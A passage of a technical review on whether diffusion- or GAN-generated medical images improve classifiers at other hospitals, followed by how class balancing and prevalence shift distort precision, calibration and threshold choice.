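Adding generated images improved results over real images alone on six of the nine datasets and made them slightly worse on APTOS 2019, MESSIDOR-2 and PAPILA. The average gain was 0.011 over real images alone and 0.007 over oversampling. On OphthalWeChat, which includes many rare diseases, oversampling accounts for 0.037 of the 0.050 gain.

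Gains for single rare classes were larger. For severe diabetic eye disease in APTOS 2019, generated images raised AUROC from 0.867 to 0.914, but oversampling raised it to 0.913. The two methods differed more in AUPRC, which was 0.348 with real images alone, 0.372 with oversampling and 0.496 with generated images, so the generated images seem to have helped mostly among the cases ranked most likely to be severe. The APTOS test set had 58 severe cases, but other test sets had far fewer cases of their rarest class, such as 5 in IDRiD and 11 in MESSIDOR-2.

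The two collections that Chen and colleagues call internal gained more, but this is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues list all 2,064 retinal scans in one of them, OCTDL, both as training data for the generator and as part of the evaluation, so the generator had probably seen the test scans. They also report identical AUROC, AUPRC and confidence intervals for OCTDL and JSIEC with generated images, which suggests a copying error.

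*Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (Rehman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on three chest X-ray collections from different hospitals. With one type of network, AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.858 on ChestX-ray14. But the classifier that scored 0.858 had trained on real images from all three collections and 84,000 generated ones, so all three tests used data from sources it had already seen. The generated set also contained 6,000 images for every disease, so part of the gain may come from balancing the classes.

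### A gain in London that did not appear in Birmingham

The clearest example of a gain that failed to carry over comes from eye screening in England. In *Augmenting a prognostic deep learning system for referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy*, Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict from a single photograph of the retina which eyes of people with diabetes would develop referable disease within two years of the photograph. Referable disease is damage to the retina, or to its centre (maculopathy), that needs closer monitoring or treatment.

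The training data came from the screening programme for South-East London. It contained 1,351 positive eyes, which went on to develop referable disease, and 71,208 negative ones. Each patient's eyes were either both in the training set or both in the test set. The researchers trained a diffusion model on all 72,559 images, conditioned on age group, sex, ethnicity, duration of diabetes, whether the eye already had mild disease, and whether it went on to develop referable disease. The model generated images of 64 × 64 pixels, which a second diffusion model enlarged to 512 × 512.

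The diffusion model generated only positive eyes, with the characteristics of the real positive patients. One, two or four of these were added to the training data for each real positive eye. A control classifier was trained on data that included each real positive eye twice instead. All versions gave extra weight to errors on positive eyes, so the baseline already used a common remedy for imbalance. The classifiers were tested on real images of 9,071 eyes from London and 2,842 from the Birmingham programme, with one eye per patient.

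| Positive eyes added to training | Positive share | AUROC, London | p-value | AUROC, Birmingham | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 0.827 | – | 0.756 | – |
| 1,351 repeated | 3.7% | 0.823 | 0.67 | 0.718 | 0.11 |
| 1,351 generated | 3.7% | 0.847 | 0.08 | 0.761 | 0.83 |
| 2,702 generated | 5.4% | 0.851 | 0.04 | 0.717 | 0.24 |
| 5,404 generated | 8.7% | 0.844 | 0.15 | 0.750 | 0.84 |

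Each p-value compares a classifier with the one that received no extra positives. In London, all three amounts of generated images raised AUROC, while repeating the real images did not. This is stronger evidence than most studies have that the generated images did more than change the class balance. However, only the largest of the three gains was significant (p = 0.04), and it would not remain so after a strict correction for three comparisons. Nderitu and colleagues report the London AUROC for this classifier as 0.851 in their results table and 0.845 in the abstract, with the same p-value. Either way, the gain is about 0.02.

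In Birmingham, the same classifier's AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.717. The Birmingham test set had 48 eyes that developed maculopathy and 11 that developed retinopathy. Some may have developed both, so there were between 48 and 59 positives. The 95% confidence interval for the change in AUROC, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.10 to +0.03. For the classifier with 1,351 generated eyes, it runs from about −0.04 to +0.05. Both intervals include a gain as large as the one in London and a considerable loss. Repeating the real positives lowered the Birmingham AUROC by 0.038, almost exactly as much as adding 2,702 generated ones, so the generated images may not have caused the fall.

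AUPRC rose by 0.032 in London and 0.056 in Birmingham. AUPRC and AUROC can move in opposite directions because AUPRC gives most weight to the top of the ranking. With about 50 positive eyes, moving three of them from the top tenth of the list to the very top would raise AUPRC by about 0.05 and AUROC by less than 0.01. If each of the other positive eyes also dropped by 5% of the list's length, AUROC would still fall by about 0.04. The AUPRC gain in Birmingham could therefore depend on three eyes. The researchers tested only the differences in AUROC for significance.

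The researchers suggest that the generated images follow the London distribution, and so help only with similar patients. Black people made up 28% of the London training group but 6% of the Birmingham test group, while South Asian people made up 7% in London and 23% in Birmingham. Only 73 of the London patients with a positive eye were South Asian. The generated eyes had the characteristics of the real positive patients, so they had the same ethnic mix. The researchers could have generated more images of South Asian patients' eyes, but the generator would have had to rely on what it had learned from those 73 patients.

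The task may also matter. The label records an outcome that occurs after the photograph and depends partly on later treatment and blood sugar, and 35% of the positive eyes had no visible retinopathy at the start. The clearest early sign is mild retinopathy, present in 65% of the positive eyes but only 14% of all eyes. When the researchers asked the generator for mild retinopathy, graders consistently saw none in the images, probably because the generator could not draw the tiny bulges in blood vessels that mark it. The classifier may have learned features from these images that were fainter and more specific to London than the signs of the disease. A generator that can draw a visible tumour or an enlarged heart would not have this problem.

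### Gains without a change in balance

Ktena and colleagues at Google generated images with the same proportions of each diagnosis as the real ones, so any gains at other hospitals did not come from balancing the classes. They trained each classifier with five random seeds and gave the generators and classifiers the same labelled images.

The chest X-ray experiment is the strictest external test of the three. The generator and the classifier learned only from 201,055 X-rays in CheXpert, and the external test used 17,723 from ChestX-ray14. Averaged over five findings, AUROC was 5.2% higher than for a classifier trained on real images. It rose by 21.1% for an enlarged heart and barely changed for collapsed lung tissue. The gains were larger there than on new patients from Stanford. The best classifier was trained only on generated images.

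The source of that gain is unclear. The generator learned from Stanford data and was conditioned only on the diagnosis, so it could not have weakened a link between the disease and the patient's sex or age. Ktena and colleagues suggest that generated images are more typical examples of each disease, and that a classifier trained on them relies less on features specific to one site. Their generator also drew 64 × 64 pixel images and enlarged them, which may have removed some of the fine texture produced by Stanford's scanners, though nobody tested this.

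The skin experiment showed a larger gain, but its test was less strict. Its labelled photographs came from Hawaii and California, and the external ones from Australia and Colombia. To simulate a shortage of one sex, the researchers kept at most 100 training images from that group. Recall for three types of skin cancer then rose by 27% on photographs from Hawaii and California and by 63.5% on those from Australia, both relative to the baseline. But the generator had also trained on unlabelled photographs from both external sites, so it had already learned from Australian images. Part of the rise in recall may also have come from the classifier diagnosing cancer more readily.

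Ktena and colleagues measured how far apart images from different sites were in the classifier's feature space. The distance was 18.6% smaller on average with generated images than with flips, rotations and colour changes. *RandAugment*, which applies random combinations of stronger image changes, brought the sites even closer but did not improve recall on the Australian images. The smaller distance alone therefore does not explain the external gain.

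### The strength of the baseline

In the microscope slide experiment, the result depended heavily on what the researchers compared with. The models had to recognise breast cancer in small patches of lymph node, and the classes were equal in size. The researchers trained the models on slides from three hospitals, chose among them using slides from a fourth, and tested on slides from a fifth. The hospitals' slides differed mainly in the colour of the stain.

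At the fifth hospital, the best classifier trained with generated images was 48.5% more accurate, in relative terms, than one trained on real patches with no augmentation. It was only 3.2% more accurate than one trained on real patches with random changes of brightness, contrast and colour, so those changes alone improved accuracy by about 44%. The classifier trained without augmentation must have been at most 67% accurate, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

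Changing the colours at random takes almost no computation and imitates how these hospitals' slides differ. A generator would have to learn the range of stains from its training slides, and cannot easily go beyond it. The best result came from doing both, with colour changes applied to the generated patches too. The remaining 3.2% is probably a better estimate of what the generator contributed, and it could still matter clinically. The 5.2% for chest X-rays is also relative to a baseline without augmentation.

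### Mixing or pretraining

The most informative external comparison so far is on chest X-rays. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) adapted Stable Diffusion to X-rays from a Boston hospital to create *RoentGen-v2*. Each prompt gave the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's summary. For every summary in the training data, they requested all eight combinations of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Other networks checked that each image matched the requested age, sex and race, and the researchers discarded the 9.4% of prompts that kept failing. That left 565,154 generated X-rays, with the findings about as common as in the real data.

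They then trained the same type of classifier in four ways, using about 66,000 real X-rays from Boston. The table shows AUROC, averaged over eight labels, on X-rays from new Boston patients and from four external sources.

| Test images | Real only | Generated only | Mixed | Pretrained on generated, then fine-tuned on real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (internal) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
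| Stanford | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| National Institutes of Health | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| Alicante | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Hanoi | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing generated images with real ones did not improve AUROC at the training hospital or in Hanoi, but it added 0.030 to 0.035 at the other three external sources. This is the reverse of the pattern in London and Birmingham. Pretraining on generated images and then fine-tuning on real ones raised AUROC at all five sources, by 0.026 in Boston and by 0.032 to 0.065 elsewhere. It also raised AUPRC at all five, for example from 0.156 to 0.195 in Alicante. The test sets were large enough to measure these differences well, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.696 to 0.705 for the real-only classifier at Stanford, for instance.

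The way the researchers wrote their prompts might explain why mixing helped only at other hospitals. In the generated images, each finding appears equally often in men and women and, apart from the discarded images, in each racial group. Among real patients, findings are not spread so evenly, and Yang and colleagues found that chest X-ray classifiers use such patterns as shortcuts. Weakening a shortcut that works in Boston would make the classifier worse there and better at hospitals where the pattern differs. Testing this would require a second generated set with the original mix of patients, which the researchers did not make.

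The advantage of pretraining has several possible causes, because the comparison changes the classifiers' starting weights as well as the order of the images. The classifiers in the first three columns started from weights learned on everyday photographs, while the one pretrained on generated chest X-rays started from random weights. A useful control would be to pretrain on real X-rays. The Boston collection holds 377,095, of which the researchers used 75,639. They left out X-rays taken from other angles and those without a usable report or patient details. Nobody knows whether pretraining on the other 300,000 would have done as well.

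They also found that a pretrained classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays for fine-tuning to match one trained on all 66,000. The real saving is smaller, because the generator had already learned from nearly all 66,000 and their written summaries. A hospital with only 10,000 X-rays could use this generator but could not build one like it from its own data.

The RoentGen-v2 results do not show how generated images affect the classification of a rare disease. The eight labels include common findings, and Moroianu and colleagues leave generating extra images of rare diseases to later work. A program extracted the labels from reports, so some are wrong.

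### When the images bring in another hospital's patients

The largest external gain in these studies came from a generator trained on far more patients than the classifier. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, Haberl, Ning and colleagues (2025) trained a GAN on bone scans from 9,170 patients in Vienna, 1,055 of whom had signs of cancer that had spread to the bones. Bone scans show where a weakly radioactive tracer collects in the body. The classifier's real training data were 181 scans from Brescia in Italy, 11 of which showed such signs.

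With the Brescia scans alone, the classifier performed close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.436 in cross-validation in Brescia and between 0.487 and 0.626 at the four test sites in Florence, Vienna, Lisbon and western China. The researchers added generated scans in the same class proportions as the real ones, and oversampled the rarer class in every version. With one generated scan per real one, AUROC rose by an average of 0.12, which was not significant. With 50 per real one, it rose by an average of 0.33 across the five sites, from about 0.54 to about 0.87.

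The same generator could also produce scans showing signs of cardiac amyloidosis, in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. For this disease, the Brescia classifier already had 68 positive scans and an AUROC of 0.900 in Brescia, 0.968 in Florence and 0.978 in Vienna. The average gain was at most 0.05, with 100 generated scans per real one. Lisbon and the Chinese hospital had no positive cases, so Florence and Vienna were the only other hospitals where the researchers could test this.

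Vienna is not a fully external site because, as Haberl and colleagues warn, the generator was trained on earlier patients from the same hospital. The other three sites were new to both models. Scans were called positive by the same physician's rule everywhere except Lisbon, where the labels came from clinical reports. This uniform labelling removes an obstacle that a classifier would face in practice.

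Classifiers trained on the generated scans alone did about as well as those that also had the Brescia scans. The 11 local cases therefore added almost nothing, and the generated scans mainly reflected what the generator had learned from about 1,000 patients in Vienna. The study does not include a classifier trained directly on the real Vienna scans, so it cannot show whether using generated scans instead reduces performance, or by how much.

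### What could explain the different results

The table compares the external results. "Unchanged" means that the disease was about as common in training with the generated images as it was in the real data.

| Experiment | Images the generator learned from | Disease share in training | Use of generated images | External result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nderitu and colleagues, eye screening | London | Raised from 1.9% to between 3.7% and 8.7% | Mixed, positives only | AUROC changed by −0.039 to +0.005, none significant |
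| Ktena and colleagues, chest X-rays | Stanford | Unchanged | Generated only | AUROC up 5.2% (relative) |
| Ktena and colleagues, slides | The three training hospitals, including 1.8 million unlabelled patches | Unchanged | Mixed, half and half | Accuracy up 3.2% (relative) over colour changes |
| Ktena and colleagues, skin | United States, plus unlabelled images from the external sites | Unchanged | Mixed, 75% generated | Recall up 63.5% (relative) in Australia |
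| Moroianu and colleagues, chest X-rays | Boston | Unchanged | Mixed | AUROC up 0.030 to 0.035 at three of four sources |
| Moroianu and colleagues, chest X-rays | Boston | Unchanged | Pretraining | AUROC up 0.032 to 0.065 at all four |
| Haberl and colleagues, bone metastases | Vienna, with about 100 times as many positives as the classifier had | Unchanged | Mixed | AUROC up about 0.33 on average, including Brescia itself |

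Extra patients explain the bone scan result well, and unlabelled images from the external sites may explain part of the skin result. Neither can explain the chest X-ray results, where the gains appeared at external hospitals even though the generators were trained on none of their images. So a generator does not need training images from a new hospital for the gains to carry over there, at least for findings with thousands of examples. Nderitu and colleagues did not try adding unlabelled Birmingham photographs to the generator's training data, which would be the most direct remedy if the London mix of patients was the problem.

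In the RoentGen-v2 experiment, pretraining clearly beat mixing, but mixing also produced gains on external data. The London classifier was trained only by mixing, so it is unknown whether a final stage of fine-tuning on real images would have helped it in Birmingham. That stage might have made up for the generator's failure to produce images of mild retinopathy.

The London study was also the only one to generate images of the positive class alone, because generating the far more numerous negative eyes would have taken too long. The model could therefore have learned to associate traces of the generator with disease, and the senior of two graders recognised every generated photograph. The other experiments generated healthy and diseased images in their real-life proportions, so a trace did not indicate disease. However, this shortcut would make the generated images less useful in both cities,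 so it does not by itself explain a gain in London and none in Birmingham.

All the external gains in the table also came from experiments that left the disease as rare as it was, and the one study that raised its share found none. The evidence on whether balancing harms performance at other hospitals is mixed. The fall after repeating the real positives suggests that it does, but the classifier with the highest positive share, 8.7%, did about as well in Birmingham as the one with no extra positives.

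Chance may explain more of the difference between the English and American results than any of these, and the results may not conflict at all. In the RoentGen-v2 experiment, the external gains from mixing were 0.030 to 0.035. A gain of that size in Birmingham would be consistent with the results for 1,351 and 5,404 generated eyes, and would fall only slightly outside the interval for 2,702.

Some evidence also suggests that internal gains carry over. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 chest X-ray classifiers on the Boston collection and found that those with a higher AUROC on the Boston data also tended to have a higher AUROC on data from elsewhere, for every combination of finding and patient characteristic they examined. But a correlation across thousands of models of varying quality can be strong even if AUROC differences of 0.02 between good models often reverse on outside data. Smaller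 gaps between patient groups on the Boston data did not reliably mean smaller gaps elsewhere.

No study has varied these factors separately while testing on the same external patients. With the London and Birmingham data, researchers could compare mixing with pretraining, positive eyes alone with both positive and negative eyes, and the London mix of patients with one closer to Birmingham's. They would also need many more positive eyes in the external test set. Judging by the p-values above, an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as London's (0.024) would take roughly 350 to 750. At Birmingham's rate of positive eyes, that means photographs of 20,000 to 43,000 patients, each followed for two years.

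## Precision and predicted probabilities where the disease rate differs

A classifier can keep its recall and false-positive rate at a new hospital and still be much less useful there if the disease is rarer, because its precision falls and its predicted probabilities become too high. This is an example of *prevalence shift*, in which the share of patients with the disease changes but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. Balancing the classes with generated images also makes the predicted probabilities too high, because it gives the training set a higher disease rate than any hospital has.

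### Precision at three disease rates

Suppose a classifier with 80% recall and a 6% false-positive rate examines 10,000 patients at each of three hospitals.

| Prevalence | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Precision | False alarms per sick patient flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 540 of 9,000 | 60% | 0.7 |
| 2% | 160 of 200 | 588 of 9,800 | 21% | 3.7 |
| 0.5% | 40 of 50 | 597 of 9,950 | 6% | 15 |

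The number of false alarms hardly changes, because most patients are healthy at all three hospitals, but the number of true alarms falls by a factor of 20. The relationship is simplest in terms of odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

odds that a flagged patient is sick = disease odds × recall / false-positive rate

To keep precision at 21% where only 0.5% of patients have the disease, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 6% to about 1.5% with no loss of recall.

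Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, measured this drop in a contest on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Eleven teams trained classifiers to find early neoplasia (cancer or the abnormal growth that precedes it) on 158 images with it and 2,937 without. The test set had 26,408 images, 12% of them with neoplasia. The organisers also tested at the rate they expect in practice, one diseased image per 100 healthy ones, by repeatedly drawing small samples of the diseased images.

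The winning classifier had an AUROC of 0.920 on the full test set. At 90% recall, its precision was 32% on that set but 3.5% at the realistic disease rate. The 32% implies a false-positive rate of about 27%, from which the odds formula predicts a precision of 3.3% at the realistic disease rate. The lower disease rate therefore explains nearly all of the drop.

The winning team had adjusted its scores for the disease rate of one in 100, but this could not raise precision at 90% recall because it did not change the images' ranking. The team had the highest AUPRC on the full test set, but another team had the highest at the realistic rate.

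### Why balanced training inflates the scores

Balancing the classes raises an ideal classifier's scores without changing its ranking, as Ma and colleagues proved. The size of the rise follows from Bayes' rule. If L is the likelihood ratio of an image and a is the effective minority share, the classifier learns

score odds = L × a / (1 − a)

At a hospital with prevalence π, the patient's true odds of disease are

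true odds = L × π / (1 − π)

Dividing the true odds by the score odds cancels L and gives the correction:

true odds = score odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [a / (1 − a)]

The corrected odds are the predicted odds multiplied by the hospital's disease odds and divided by the training set's disease odds. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, and a balanced training set has disease odds of 1. At 2% prevalence, the disease odds are 0.0204, so the corrected odds are 0.184 and the probability is 0.155. At 0.5% prevalence, the probability is 0.043, so a doctor who took the 0.9 literally would expect nine in ten such patients to be sick when fewer than one in 20 would be.

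The correction depends on the effective minority share. If developers added 2,250 generated images instead of 9,600, so that 20% of the training images were diseased, a score of 0.9 would correspond to a 0.42 probability of disease at 2% prevalence. Developers who release a classifier therefore also need to report this share.

### Balancing in clinical prediction studies

The clearest measurements of this inflation come from studies that balanced the classes by resampling patient records, not by generating images. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) predicted whether an ovarian tumour was malignant from the woman's age, the tumour's diameter and the number of small growths projecting from its wall. Of the 3,369 women in the data, 20% had a malignant tumour. The researchers fitted logistic regression to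 the records of 2,695 women, using the original data and three balanced versions made by discarding benign cases, repeating malignant ones or adding synthetic malignant ones with SMOTE. They tested each model on the other 674 women.

Every version had an average AUROC between 0.79 and 0.80, but calibration differed greatly. The *calibration intercept* is the amount to add to every predicted logit to make the predictions right on average, so a negative value means the predictions are too high. It was about 0.05 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it, which means the balanced models overstated the odds of cancer about fourfold. The odds correction gives an expected intercept of −1.44 for these data, so the change in class balance accounts for nearly all of the error.

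At a threshold of 0.5, the models trained on the original data found about 30% of the cancers, with a specificity of 96%. Either balancing the data or lowering the original models' threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, raised recall to around 70% and lowered specificity to about 76%.

van den Goorbergh and colleagues then simulated 24 scenarios, 2,000 times each, with the outcome affecting 30%, 10% or 1% of patients. The median AUROC without balancing was never lower than with it. At 1%, balancing gave a median intercept of −4.5 or lower, which means that the predicted odds were at least 90 times too high. Shifting all the logits by one constant, estimated from the original training data, almost always repaired the intercept. But SMOTE also tended to make the predictions too extreme, with high risks too high relative to low ones, and a constant shift cannot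 repair that.

Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, reached similar conclusions for logistic regression and tree-based models, using two kinds of simulated data and records from the International Stroke Trial. Models trained on resampled data were very poorly calibrated. Correcting their predictions for the change in class balance generally improved calibration without changing AUROC.

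The correction may be less reliable for more flexible models. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning* reports that balancing never improved calibration in its simulations, and that recalibration did not always remove the resulting overestimate of risk.

*Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* is more favourable to balancing. In its case study, recall rose with every algorithm, although the models overestimated risk. It argues that such models can still be useful where a clinic only needs to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. That is reasonable if the clinic sets the threshold using the model's own scores, but lowering the threshold on a model trained without balancing might give the same result.

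The calibration results should carry over to generated images, because the change in class balance inflates the predicted probabilities whatever the source of the added cases. The AUROC results are weaker evidence about generated images, because a model with three predictors and more than 500 malignant cases has little room to improve, while an image network trained on 200 diseased patients may have much more.

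### Correcting scores without local diagnoses

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment*, studied 30 medical image classification tasks. They found that ignoring a change in prevalence could seriously harm calibration, the choice of threshold and estimates of performance. They could estimate the prevalence at the new site from data accurately enough to adjust the classifier without new labels.

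A common way to estimate the prevalence at a new hospital starts with the training prevalence as the first estimate. A program corrects every score from the hospital for the current estimate, takes the average corrected score as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. If many patients have high scores, the estimate rises.

Some popular recalibration methods cannot correct for a difference in prevalence. *Temperature scaling* divides every logit by the same number, so a score of 0.5, whose logit is 0, stays at 0.5. *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* (Sherif, Elsayed and Deif, 2026) used a collection in which 26.1% of the development patients had cancer, compared with 47.8% of the test patients. A calibrated score of 0.5 from the development patients should become 0.72 for the test patients.

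In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tried the odds correction on a public network that reads electrical recordings of the heart rather than images. Among 45,878 patients at a new hospital, the average predicted probability for each of 11 heart conditions was between 28% and 42%, although the conditions affected 0.6% to 22.4% of patients. After the researchers shifted the scores using the published disease rates of the training data, the average prediction for narrowing of the aortic valve, which 5.1% of the patients had, fell from 40.4% to 4.6%.

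The correction worked less well where the training rate was far from the local rate. For fluid around the heart, which 0.6% of the new patients had, the average prediction was still about 2%. Recalibration on local diagnoses removed that gap.

### When the appearance changes too

The odds correction assumes that L stays the same, meaning that sick and healthy patients each look as they did in training. A new scanner can break this assumption. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) tested classifiers of dividing cells on a slide scanner absent from their training data. One network had an F1 of 0.725 with its original threshold. Estimating the new prevalence from the scores and correcting for it lowered F1 to 0.552. The scanner had shifted the share of cells that the network called positive, and the correction treated this shift as a change in prevalence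 and exaggerated it.

An alternative is to reset the threshold so that the classifier flags the same share of cells as before. This assumes that the scanner has changed but the prevalence has not. Resetting the threshold raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.760 at the new scanner's own rate of dividing cells. It lowered F1 from 0.609 to 0.566 after resampling so that only 20% of cells were dividing, compared with 32% to 45% on the original scanners. A hospital cannot reliably tell from scores alone whether the equipment or the disease rate has changed, so it needs some local diagnoses.

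Generated images can break the assumption even at the hospital that supplied the training data. If the generator never produces a certain subtype, balancing adds no diseased images that look like it, so an ideal classifier's scores for patients who have it do not rise. The correction still lowers those scores, so a correct score of 0.155 would become 0.004. If the network relies on traces the generator leaves in its images, balancing barely raises any real patient's score, and the correction makes them all too low.

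Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, found a similar problem with collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a drain. In their training X-rays, 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of the others. The network learned a different disease rate for each group, so it overestimated the risk for patients with a drain and underestimated it for those without.

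The classifier's AUROC was only 0.23 on a test of collapsed lungs without drains and other lungs with drains. Recalibrating it separately for X-rays with and without drains, to the same prevalence, raised this to 0.73, but AUROC on the cases that fitted the training pattern fell from 0.995 to about the same level. The test sets had only 100 X-rays in all. Doctors can see a drain, but they usually cannot tell which patients have a subtype that the generator neglected, so this recalibration would be hard to apply to those subtypes.

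### Choosing a threshold for one hospital

Once the probabilities are right, the threshold follows from the relative cost of the two errors. If a missed case is as costly as r false alarms, flagging a patient is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds

1 / (1 + r)

If a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm (r = 9), the threshold is a 10% probability of disease. Reversing the odds correction converts this to a balanced classifier score of 0.50 at 10% prevalence, 0.84 at 2% and 0.96 at 0.5%. A hospital that keeps the default threshold of 0.5 is in effect treating a missed case as 49 times as bad as a false alarm at 2% prevalence, and 199 times as bad at 0.5%.

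*Net benefit*, which van den Goorbergh and colleagues used to compare their models, puts both errors on one scale. It equals the number of sick patients flagged minus 1/r times the number of false alarms. The table gives net benefit per 10,000 patients for r = 9 at the two thresholds from the earlier example.

| Prevalence | Higher threshold (recall 50%, false-positive rate 1%) | Lower threshold (recall 80%, false-positive rate 6%) |
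|---|---|---|
| 10% | 490 | 740 |
| 2% | 89 | 95 |
| 0.5% | 14 | −26 |

The lower threshold is much better than the higher one at 10% prevalence and slightly better at 2%. At 0.5%, the lower threshold is worse than flagging nobody, while the higher one still helps a little. A threshold that suits a specialist clinic can therefore be harmful in a screening programme, even if the classifier works equally well in both.

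Clinicians and patients have to supply the cost ratio, because it depends on what happens after an alarm and after a missed case. The hospital can estimate prevalence from confirmed diagnoses among the kind of patients the classifier will be used on. If 50 of 10,000 consecutive patients had the disease, the 95% confidence interval for prevalence would run from about 0.38% to 0.66%, and a balanced classifier's score of 0.9 would mean a 3% to 6% probability of disease. A collection that deliberately includes extra sick patients can be used to estimate recall, but not prevalence.

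The hospital also needs a local sample with known diagnoses to check recall, the false-positive rate and calibration. In *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization*, the best thresholds ranged from 0.050 to 0.245 across datasets. The paper describes a procedure in which the hospital freezes the network and divides its local patients into a calibration group and a test group. The hospital uses the calibration group to adjust the probabilities and then to choose the threshold, and evaluates the result once on the test group. If the calibration group has only a few dozen sick patients, estimating a single shift for all the logits is safer than a more complicated adjustment.

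The threshold may need changing again once the classifier is in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes two screening services that began with thresholds chosen on historical data. The AI system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the team reset the thresholds using new local data, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A hospital can track the share of patients flagged without waiting for diagnoses, and for a rare disease this share is close to the false-positive rate. To learn how many cases the classifier misses, the hospital has to follow up the patients it did not flag.
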